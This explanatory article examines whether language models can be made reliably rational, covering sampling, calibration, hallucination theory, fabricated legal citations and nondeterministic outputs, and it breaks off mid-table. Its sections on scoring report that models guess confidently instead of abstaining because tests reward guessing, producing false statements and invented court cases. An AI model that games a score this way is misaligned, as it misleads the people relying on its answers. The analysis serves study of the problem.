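# Can language models be made reliably rational across all inputs?

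## What it means to be rational on every input

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. Chatbots, coding assistants and research agents run on these models, and their abilities are uneven. In August 2026 ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, began work on open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. It settled nine of them with computer-checked proofs, according to Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* By that November, a public database listed over 2,000 court decisions from various countries that dealt with material an AI had made up, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Whether anyone can make language models reliably rational across all inputs depends on how the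 models produce text, how many inputs there are, and what "rational" and "reliably" mean.

### From prompt to text

Models work on tokens, units of text that may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe a language model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. Software then picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the function again. In their example, the model is asked who directed *Fight Club*. The first token picked may be "David", and after "David" is added, the next may be "Fincher". A thousand-word answer takes more than a thousand of these steps.

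Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through one step with toy numbers. A customer-support program has four candidate tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. The network gives them raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A formula called softmax turns each score z into a probability:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

T is a setting called temperature, and the sum runs over all the candidates. With T at 1, the probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. A "greedy" decoder always takes the most likely token. A sampling decoder picks a token at random according to these probabilities, so it denies the request in roughly one run in fifty on the same input. The chance of a denial drops to 0.1% at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 7.9% at 2. It never reaches zero, because the exponential of any number is positive. Only a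 decoder that drops the least likely tokens, as some do, rules a token out altogether.

The scores come from training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in huge amounts of text, mostly from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the network's billions of parameters to put more probability on the token that actually came next. This procedure doesn't check whether sentences are true, so the model learns to favor true ones only to the extent that the training text does. Developers call the result a base model, which then goes through post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the main forms of post-training: further training on chosen examples, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

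Much of the recent progress comes from reasoning systems, which produce intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before the final answer. The model generates these steps token by token like any other text, and each one becomes part of the input for the next, so an early step can help or spoil everything after it. Post-training and reasoning change the model's probabilities a great deal, but the resulting system is still a function from token sequences to probabilities. Its probabilities on sequences that nobody has tried are whatever training happened to produce.

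### Why nobody can try every prompt

With a vocabulary of 100,000 (10^5) tokens, there are (10^5)^50, or 10^250, possible prompts that are exactly 50 tokens long, which is two or three sentences. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10^50 prompts. A machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10^24 years to finish. Real prompts often include whole documents and run to many thousands of tokens. Testing each prompt once would not be enough either, because a model that samples its output can answer the same prompt well on one trial and badly on another.

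Like language models, a circuit that adds two 64-bit whole numbers has too many possible inputs to test them all, about 3.4 × 10^38. Designers instead prove from the circuit's layout that it adds every pair correctly. The count of 10^250 therefore makes it impossible to test a language model on every input, but it doesn't rule out a proof that covers them all, although impossibility theorems set separate limits.

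Proof is hard here partly because there is no specification, an exact statement of what counts as correct behaviour. Such a statement exists for addition but not for "answer the user's question well". The network also has no parts with known functions, as a circuit does, that a proof could analyse one by one. Testers face a similar problem. *PromptPex* (2025), which presents a tool for generating tests of prompts, points out that programmers can measure how much of a program a test exercises but have no such measure for a prompt. Without one, a thousand passed tests may all have checked for the same weakness.

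### Three senses of "rational"

Philosophers commonly divide rationality into theoretical rationality, which concerns whether beliefs are reasonable, and practical rationality, which concerns decisions. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this division to language models. *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025) makes much the same division but uses the terms "epistemic" and "instrumental". In its medical example, a model that assists with a diagnosis has to read the clinical data accurately and then recommend the safest and most effective treatment. The model could give sound odds for each treatment and still recommend the one with worse odds. The usual formal standard for such choices is expected utility, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability.

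Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have degrees of confidence, but judge the evidence inconclusive. They describe three ways researchers try to measure such confidence. Researchers can ask the model for a percentage. They can ask the same question a hundred times and count the answers, so that 95 answers of "David Fincher" suggest about 95% confidence. Or they can ask for "true" or "false" and read off the probability of each token. These methods may give different results, and some critics hold that a model only imitates rational speech. But a false citation in a brief causes a lawyer the same trouble whether or not these critics are right, so "belief" here means whatever these methods measure.

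Neither kind of rationality covers conduct that keeps to its intended purpose, which is what people often have in mind when they ask for a model that behaves sensibly. A system can depart from its purpose steadily or erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by running each task many times, usually at least 30, and splitting the error:

error = bias² + variance

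A model's error comes from bias if it picks the same wrong option on every run, and from variance if it picks a different option nearly every time. In tests of models from 2025 or earlier, the longer the models spent reasoning and taking actions, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. The absolute levels may well have changed since. Combining the answers of several runs can average out variance, but it doesn't correct a model that reliably pursues the wrong aim.

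Success in one of these senses does not guarantee success in the others. A model is coherent if its beliefs fit with each other and with its choices, whether or not the beliefs are true. Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability to a statute still being in force and 5% to its having been repealed, and drafts its advice to match. If Parliament repealed the statute last year, the model is wrong but still coherent. A model can also be accurate but incoherent. It might answer 98 of 100 history questions correctly, yet assign a 70% probability to a treaty dating from before 1950 and 60% to its dating from 1950 or later. A harmful output need not be irrational. When a model gives someone a working method for making a poison gas, its facts may be correct and its steps may suit that person's aim. The only failure is that the output does not serve the purpose the developer intended.

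### Calibration

It is hard to judge whether a model's confidence in a single answer was reasonable just from whether the answer was right. The standard test, calibration, uses many answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, define a predictor as calibrated if a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct. A model that always gives 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is calibrated, even though nobody can tell beforehand which answers will be wrong.

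A useful confidence score has to match the success rate and also separate likely errors from unlikely ones. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 90 right. The first assigns 90% confidence to every answer. The second assigns 95% to 80 answers, of which 76 are right, and 70% to the other 20, of which 14 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated. If a human reviewer has time to recheck only 20 answers, with the first model they have to choose at random and will catch two of the ten errors on average. With the second, they can recheck the 20 answers with lower confidence and catch six.

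A model can rank problems by how likely it is to solve them, at least roughly, without giving accurate probabilities. Khaitan and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of resolving, and state a probability for each. On the 87 that were properly posed and still open, the average forecast was 61.7% and the success rate was 10.3%. The forecasts were far too high, but they had some value as a ranking, since the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70. The study covered one model in one field, on problems the model picked itself, so it is weak evidence of how large the gap would be on easier work.

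A model's calibration can vary with the difficulty of the questions. Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. These errors can cancel out in an overall score. If a model gives every answer 80% confidence, and gets 70% right on the hard half of a test and 90% on the easy half, it appears perfectly calibrated overall even though it is overconfident on the hard half and underconfident on the easy half. Any claim about calibration therefore has to specify the set of questions it covers. Calibration also can't be inferred from accuracy. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 questions, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

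### Four strengths of assurance

The word "reliably" is at least as ambiguous as "rational". A lawyer who asks a model for court cases in support of an argument wants no fabricated citations, meaning references to a case, paper or quotation that does not exist. Hicks recounts the best-known instance, *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. A vendor could make four quite different promises about fabricated citations.

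The strongest guarantee is that no input will ever produce a fabricated citation. This is mathematically false for a language model alone with ordinary sampling, because softmax gives every token, and therefore every string of tokens, some probability, including the name of a case that never existed. A checker, which is a separate program that accepts or rejects the model's output, can make the guarantee hold for the whole system by blocking any citation that is not in a register of real cases. The guarantee then depends on the checker and the register rather than on the model's behavior.

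A system can also keep a promise of this kind trivially, because if it refuses every request it never fabricates anything. Any measure of abstention, or declining to answer, therefore has to be paired with coverage, the share of questions that get a definite answer. Demir (2026) measured this trade-off in *Commit or Abstain?*. Each test item showed a passage from a US court opinion that cited a case, and asked which of several holdings, or rulings on a point of law, the case was cited for. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir had replaced the right holding with a wrong one, so that "none of these" was correct. Six text-generating models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option and writes no text, did so in 30%, but it also abstained on 26% of the items that did have a right holding, compared with under 8% for every text-generating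 model.

A worst-case guarantee can also cover every input in a specified set, such as 500 fixed questions about one country's statutes. If the decoder is greedy and the software and hardware conditions are frozen, an engineer can run all 500, check each citation and know that the guarantee holds for each question. The guarantee does not extend to a reworded question. A good test score does not provide this guarantee, though the two are easy to confuse. On *NitiBench+* (2026), a set of questions on Thai law, 13 proprietary models with a search tool invented citations at a rate at or near zero. That is a very good average on a specified set, but it does not guarantee the same result if the questions are run again.

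A statistical guarantee bounds the probability of failure for requests from a stated source, such as one law firm, but doesn't rule out failure on any particular request. If a random sample of 3,000 of the firm's requests produces no fabricated citations, the firm can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one request in a thousand produces one, because at a rate of one in a thousand there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none in the sample (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). That may be enough for a law firm but not for a company with a hundred million users, because the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of requests. If each request fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n requests is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is one in a million, a test of 1,000 requests has a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while a million requests in use have a 63% chance of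 producing at least one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, observe that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day.

They try to close that gap by measuring how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour and projecting how the worst cases grow with the number of queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a similar method to estimate the chance that some unseen query carries more than a chosen level of risk. Such estimates hold only while the queries come from the same source. If the firm takes on maritime cases, the inputs in use will differ from those in the test, which is called a distribution shift, and the old bound will no longer apply.

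Most published figures are measured averages, which guarantee nothing about inputs outside the test. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight ChatGPT models released between late 2023 and late 2025 and checked more than 8,000 citations. The best model, a GPT-4o release from mid-2024, fabricated 1.23% of its citations, and the later GPT-5.1 fabricated 6.57%. Lawyers file whole briefs, however, and if errors were independent, about 12% of ten-citation briefs from the GPT-4o release and 49% from GPT-5.1 would contain at least one fabrication. Errors probably cluster, which would lower both figures.

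The averages also depend on what counts as a failure. Liu and colleagues counted cases that do not exist or whose name and reference do not match, but left out real cases cited for something they do not support. Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 court matters on a public tracker involved a real authority that did not support the point. The averages depend just as much on the reference data. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) describes checking the same text against two versions of one national legal registry, built ten weeks apart. The measured hallucination rate, the share of citations that seemed not to exist, went from 15–21% to 0.1–1.1%, and the ranking of the four systems changed. A filter that used the poorer registry would have met its guarantee on every input, but only by rejecting a great many genuine citations.

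## Why models invent facts and citations

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

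One explanation for invented facts and citations has two parts. First, pretraining leads a base model to make such errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. Second, developers then compare models on tests that give a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same mark, so a model that guesses outscores one that answers "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, revises this argument and adds new experiments.

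### Errors from error-free text

Models repeat falsehoods from the internet, but they would hallucinate even without them. To prove this, Kalai and colleagues start from the premise that producing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. They consider a finite set of plausible texts, such as every statement that gives some person's birthday, and divide it into a set of valid texts, V, and a set of errors, E, with sizes |V| and |E|. The training text is a finite sample from a source, p, that never produces an error. The trained model has its own probabilities, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability of the texts in E under p̂.

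The "Is-It-Valid" problem is a yes-or-no exam about these texts. Half of the questions show a text from p, and the right answer is "valid". The other half show a text picked at random from E, and the right answer is "error". Any language model can double as a classifier for this exam: it accepts a text if p̂ gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. The share of questions that the classifier gets wrong is err_iiv. Kalai and colleagues prove that

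err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model assigns to the texts the classifier accepts and the total probability that the source assigns to those same texts.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the classifier accepts an error, the model must give that text a probability above 1/|E|. Any particular error appears on the exam with a probability of only 1/(2|E|), so the text adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If the classifier rejects valid texts, the model gives each of them at most 1/|E|, or at most |V|/|E| in total. The source may give them far more. But if δ is small, the model and the source give about the same total probability to all the rejected texts,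 valid and invalid. So if the model gives the valid ones less than the source does, the difference goes to errors.

The bound can be very tight, as the example of a single birthday shows. Suppose the training text never mentions a woman's birthday, so the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, of which one is valid and 364 are errors. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It is right about every false date and wrong about the true one, which makes up half the exam, so err_iiv is 1/2. It accepts nothing, so δ is 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365. Both round to 99.73%.

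Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave too little total probability to the texts above the threshold, multiplying all their probabilities by a common factor would improve its predictions of the training text. An algorithm that has finished improving its predictions would already have made such a simple correction. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything escapes the bound because it never errs, but its δ is close to 1 and it is useless for predicting text. The theorem therefore applies to calibrated base models. Post-training often makes a model less calibrated, and Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. The impossibility theorems address the separate question of whether every useful system must err.

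### Counting the facts that appear once

Calculating the bound requires a value for err_iiv. For arbitrary facts, where nothing about the question helps to predict the answer, Kalai and colleagues replace err_iiv with the singleton rate, sr, which can in principle be computed from the training text. It is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples.

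Suppose the training text contains 100 statements of birthdays. Eighty are about celebrities who each appear many times, and 20 are about people who each appear once. The singleton rate is then 20%, and a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from an estimator devised by Alan Turing. If one of the 100 statements is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the person it names appears nowhere in the other 99. Similarly, the next statement from the source has roughly a 20% chance of being about someone new. A calibrated base model gives dates for such people about as often as the source does, and nearly all of its dates are wrong. The 20% estimates how often questions concern people who were absent from the training text, so it applies even if the model remembers everyone it read about once.

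The full theorem has some correction terms. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to a question c. For birthdays |E_c| is 364. With 100 million training examples, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the lower bound is about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1% under the same conditions, so "about 20%" is close to exact. At the other extreme are the capitals of countries. The training text mentions nearly all of them many times, the singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

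These results assume that each fact has a single wording, that knowing the answer to one question doesn't help answer another, and that users' questions come from the same source as the training text. Real training text contains errors, and real users ask about other things, so Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates in practice. They report that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the relationship between hallucination, calibration and the singleton rate.

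Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a developer can't prevent hallucination just by giving up calibration. Under their assumptions, a model that produces statements outside its training text will hallucinate with high probability whether or not it is calibrated, and more training text alone doesn't fix this. The key assumption is that nothing in the training text makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. That is reasonable for birthdays but false for arithmetic, where a model can correctly add two numbers it has never seen together. The result is therefore best read as a limit on arbitrary facts, and much of what people want from a model is not that kind of fact.

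Some errors come from how a model represents a problem rather than from a gap in its training text. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The word's spelling is well known, but the model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens rather than as separate letters. A better model can fix this error without any new facts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out one letter at a time and found the single D.

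### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a base model to say "I don't know", and to some extent it does. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Suppose a model knows 60 of 100 answers and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the rest correctly. If it abstains on those 40 it scores 60, and if it guesses it scores about 70. The guesses also produce about 30 false statements, which the test doesn't penalize.

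A penalty for errors changes the sum. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0 points and a wrong answer −L. With a chance c of being right, a guess earns on average

c − (1 − c)L

This is above zero only when c is greater than L/(1 + L). To make abstention pay whenever confidence is below some threshold t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

L = t/(1 − t)

A confidence threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% requires 3, and a threshold of 90% requires 9. The first version of the paper incorrectly lists the penalty for 75% as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile from a confidence of 67%. The *Nature* version correctly lists it as 3. With that penalty, the model in the example scores 60 if it abstains and −20 if it guesses.

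Examiners have long used such penalties, for example in Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the prompt, so the model can adjust to the stakes, and to do this in the popular tests that developers already quote rather than in special hallucination tests. Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an honest "I don't know" may well get 3 or 4, while a fair answer with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

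Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and the results show how much the scoring matters. The first three columns below give the results as percentages of all questions, and the other three are calculated from the formula.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
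| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 |

In the ordinary test, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made more than three times as many false statements. When the prompt told both models to always give their best guess, GPT-5-mini did slightly better, answering 21.8% of questions correctly against 20.2% for o4-mini. Its lower accuracy in the ordinary test came from its abstentions rather than from having less knowledge.

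In a second experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested whether a developer who looks only at scores would adopt a simple method of reducing hallucination. The model answers each question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. When the prompt didn't state a scoring rule, the method lowered the accuracy of all four models tested, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which fell from 71% to 61%. When the prompt stated the rule, the method raised every model's score at every penalty, partly because it could choose the better of the two answers when there was no penalty for errors. The models still adjusted too little to the penalties. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by never answering.

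The algebra is correct, but it doesn't establish how much of the hallucination in today's models comes from this incentive. The experiment doesn't establish this either, because it measures whether a method would score well on a leaderboard and doesn't compare the results of training one model under each scoring rule. GPT-5-mini is some evidence against the strongest form of the claim. OpenAI released it with a lower accuracy score than an older model but far fewer errors, so developers evidently care about more than accuracy.

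### How often leading models guess

Some of the scoring has changed since. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that counts each wrong answer against the model. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models get no search tool and are told to answer only if they are confident. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. When the test came out, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored zero and come fourth.

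The test also has a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines it as

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate is the share of the questions a model didn't get right on which it gave a wrong answer, instead of abstaining or giving a partial one. It is not the share of all questions that the model gets wrong, or the share of its answers that are wrong. In late 2026 the lowest rate was 4%, for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. A year earlier, on the original version, Jackson and colleagues measured a rate of 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5 at high effort, although no model they tested was more accurate.

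Such figures show how a model behaves when it doesn't know something, and it would be a mistake to read them as a ranking of how often models mislead people. The model with the highest main score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, was right on 79% of the questions and had a score of 67, so it must have been wrong on about 12%. That is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right, which means a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. A much weaker model can have a far lower rate and still make more false statements. In the original test, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of only 26%, but it was right on just 16% of the questions, so it gave wrong answers to about 22% of them. (The newer version has dropped the questions that had become too easy, so these two models did not take quite the same test.)

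The rate can even rise when a model improves. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 8, its rate is 12/20, or 60%. If it then learns the answers to the 8 questions it skipped, it gets 88 right and 12 wrong, and its rate is 100%. The rate should therefore be read alongside accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes both in the firm's overall Intelligence Index. Accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. This gives developers who want a high place on the index some reason to reduce guessing, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues had asked for.

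### How a model comes to answer or abstain

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside a model when it answers a question it should have declined. The experimenters gave a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions to ten models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Some of the unanswerable questions had no known answer, and others came with a document from which the experimenters had left out the necessary fact.

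The method uses the raw scores a model computes before producing the first token of its reply. Some tokens typically begin an abstention, such as "Unsure" or the start of "Don't know". Nguyen and colleagues calculate a margin by subtracting the highest score among these tokens from the highest score among all others. A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. In one unanswerable example the margin was 3.25, which under the softmax formula makes the most likely opening of an answer about 26 times as probable as the most likely opening of an abstention. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained.

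Each layer of a language model has several components that add their output to a running total, so researchers can break the margin down, to a good approximation, into a contribution from each component. Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to every component and trained the gates to widen the margin on answerable questions and narrow it on unanswerable ones. In one run they also pushed all the gates toward open, and in another toward shut. Most gates moved as pushed. The components whose gates did not, typically about 5% of the total, are the ones that matter for the decision.

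In all ten models, the components that favour answering were concentrated in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining. The running total of their contributions favoured answering through roughly the first 80% of the layers, even on questions where the model finally abstained. The later push towards abstention was often too weak to reverse this. On average, the models still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

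Strengthening the late components does not solve the problem on its own. When Nguyen and colleagues strengthened them by up to three times, unwarranted answers fell from about 30% to 20%, but unwarranted abstentions rose from 32% to about 42%. Even at a thousand times their normal strength, these components did not stop all the unwarranted answers. A small separate classifier, given the contributions of the selected components, correctly judged whether a question was answerable in 81% of cases, compared with 69% for the margin itself. A similar classifier given the same number of other components, chosen at random, also reached only 69%. The models therefore contained usable information about what they could not answer, but their output used it poorly.

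When Nguyen and colleagues removed the components that supposedly favour answering, the models switched from abstaining to answering far more often than the reverse, which is the opposite of what we would expect if those components only favoured answering. They evidently also help to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so the picture of an early push and a late correction is a simplification. The study covers only unanswerable questions, so it doesn't address cases where a model gives the wrong date for a treaty when the right one is in every textbook. It also doesn't show that the way tests are scored produced the imbalance. Developers can also train models to abstain, which has its own benefits and drawbacks.

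### Why citations are a hard case

A citation combines a rigid format with arbitrary facts. A real example is *United States v. Farris*, 171 F.4th 920 (6th Cir. 2026), a decision of the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, found in volume 171 of the fourth series of the *Federal Reporter* at page 920. Models have seen this format so often that they reproduce it almost perfectly, but the volume and page can't be predicted from the names. By the reasoning of the Is-It-Valid problem, a base model should get the format right and often get the contents wrong, and a reader who judges by the format won't notice the errors.

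Because models write one token at a time, the format of a citation also makes it hard to stop partway through. After "171 F.4th" the next token is almost certain to be a number, since legal writers almost never break off a citation to say they don't know the rest. A model that is going to abstain therefore has to do so before it begins the citation. Every part of the citation must also be right. If a model got each of five parts right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it would still get about one citation in ten wrong.

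Rarity may explain errors about an obscure trial-court ruling, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that it explains invented references in general. Authors publicize their work, so a book or article tends to appear on personal web pages, in publication lists and in other people's references. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, yet they have been a prominent source of hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the fault lies in how the model represents the information, as it does when models miscount letters. A neural network stores titles, names and dates less reliably than a simple database built from the same text would. If they are right, training a model on more legal text will help less than letting it consult a register.

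Models may also invent citations when a request assumes something false. A lawyer who asks for a case supporting an argument, for example, assumes that one exists. If no court has ruled that way, the question is unanswerable. Nguyen and colleagues studied this kind of question, where a model should abstain but often doesn't. Retrieval, which means searching real documents before answering, reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which Magesh and colleagues found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that use retrieval.

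### What the court record can show

The widely publicized 2023 sanctions in *Mata v. Avianca* did not stop other lawyers from making the same mistake, although Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, recalls expecting the story to deter them. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-fabricated material. By late May 2025 it held 116 cases from 12 countries, 20 of them from that month. By the end of the year it held about 712, roughly 90% of them from 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill (2026), a legal software vendor, reported from the database's page that the total was 2,184 on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. The list had grown by about five cases a day since the end of 2025.

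Opposing counsel does not always catch fabricated citations. In a June 2026 Mississippi case, both sides cited decisions that do not exist. Fabricated cases can also appear in the law reports, because a judge who objects to them may name them in a genuine opinion. Legal databases have therefore had to decide how to represent cases that never existed, the main subject of the UNC Law Library article.

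Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, is valuable as a record of harm, but it can't measure how often models fabricate citations. It contains only what a court noticed and wrote about. If a lawyer catches an invented case before filing, or nobody looks it up, it never reaches the list. Charlotin says that the total number of fake citations is necessarily larger than what the database tracks. The database also excludes invented references in research papers. It overcounts slightly too, because it includes some decisions in which a party alleged the use of AI and nobody confirmed it.

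The count of fabrications caught in court filings also doesn't give a rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with a language model. A rising total could come from wider use, more careful judges or worse models. Suppose courts caught 100 fabrications in 10,000 AI-assisted filings one year and 2,000 in a million a few years later. The count would have grown twentyfold, but the rate of detected fabrications would have fallen from 1% to 0.2%. A controlled test, such as Liu and colleagues' check of every citation in a known set of answers, does give a rate, but only for the prompts and models tested.

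## Why the same question can get different answers

A lawyer who asks a model the same question twice may get a real case the first time and an invented one the second. Much of this variation comes from randomly sampling tokens. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic adds some variation even when sampling is turned off. Rewording a question can also change the answer, even if the meaning stays the same. These causes need different remedies, and a model that gives the same answer every time can still be wrong.

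### Sampling and rounding

With random sampling, small chances add up over a long answer. If the most likely token has a 99% probability at every step, a 200-token answer has only a 13% chance of taking the most likely token throughout (0.99^200 ≈ 0.13). Most departures are harmless, such as "big" for "large", but a single early one can lead to a different argument and conclusion.

Users who want repeatable answers set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most likely next token. Even then, the same prompt often produces different text. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, gave five models eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ten times each, at temperature zero. On some sets, accuracy was up to 15 percentage points higher in the best run than in the worst. GPT-4o answered 88% of the college mathematics questions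 correctly in at least one run but only 44% in all ten, and it didn't write exactly the same text in all ten runs for any of them.

The variation starts with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. A model's scores for the next token come from billions of such sums.

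This alone doesn't explain why the order would change between runs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) attributes the change to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects how the software divides up the sums, so one person's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The paper rejects the common explanation that the many cores of a graphics chip finish their work in an unpredictable order, because the operations that models use to generate text give bit-for-bit identical results when repeated on the same data. Atil and colleagues could only guess at the cause, since most of their tests ran on other companies' servers, but one of their models gave repeatable output when they ran it on their own machines without the usual techniques for increasing speed.

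Rounding differences are tiny, so they matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. The lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, but rounding could also decide a near tie between a real case and an invented one.

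When the lab rewrote the operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The new operations were slower. In a test with a smaller model, a workload that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode, based on the lab's work, that makes outputs repeatable in a widely available program for running language models.

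An engineer who checks a model's answers to 500 fixed questions once, and wants the result to hold from then on, needs this kind of fix. Without it, an answer that passed the check when traffic was low might change when traffic is high. The fix doesn't make the model more accurate, though.

### One success or success every time

Developers score repeated tries in two ways with confusingly similar names. A model's pass@k is the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds, and its pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then

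pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If a model has a 90% chance of success on each try, the chance that at least one of eight tries succeeds (pass@8) is 99.999999%, but the chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) is only 43%. Pass@8 is the relevant figure for a mathematician who can run eight attempts at a proof and let a computer pick out a valid one, while pass^8 is relevant for a shop whose system handles eight refunds a day with nobody checking them.

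Real tries at one question are not independent in this way. Every try uses the same model and prompt, so a first success is evidence that the model can handle that question, and it makes a second success more likely. The average success rate therefore doesn't determine pass^k. All three models below succeed on 90% of single tries.

| Chance of success on each question | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
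| 90% on every question | over 99.99% | 43% |
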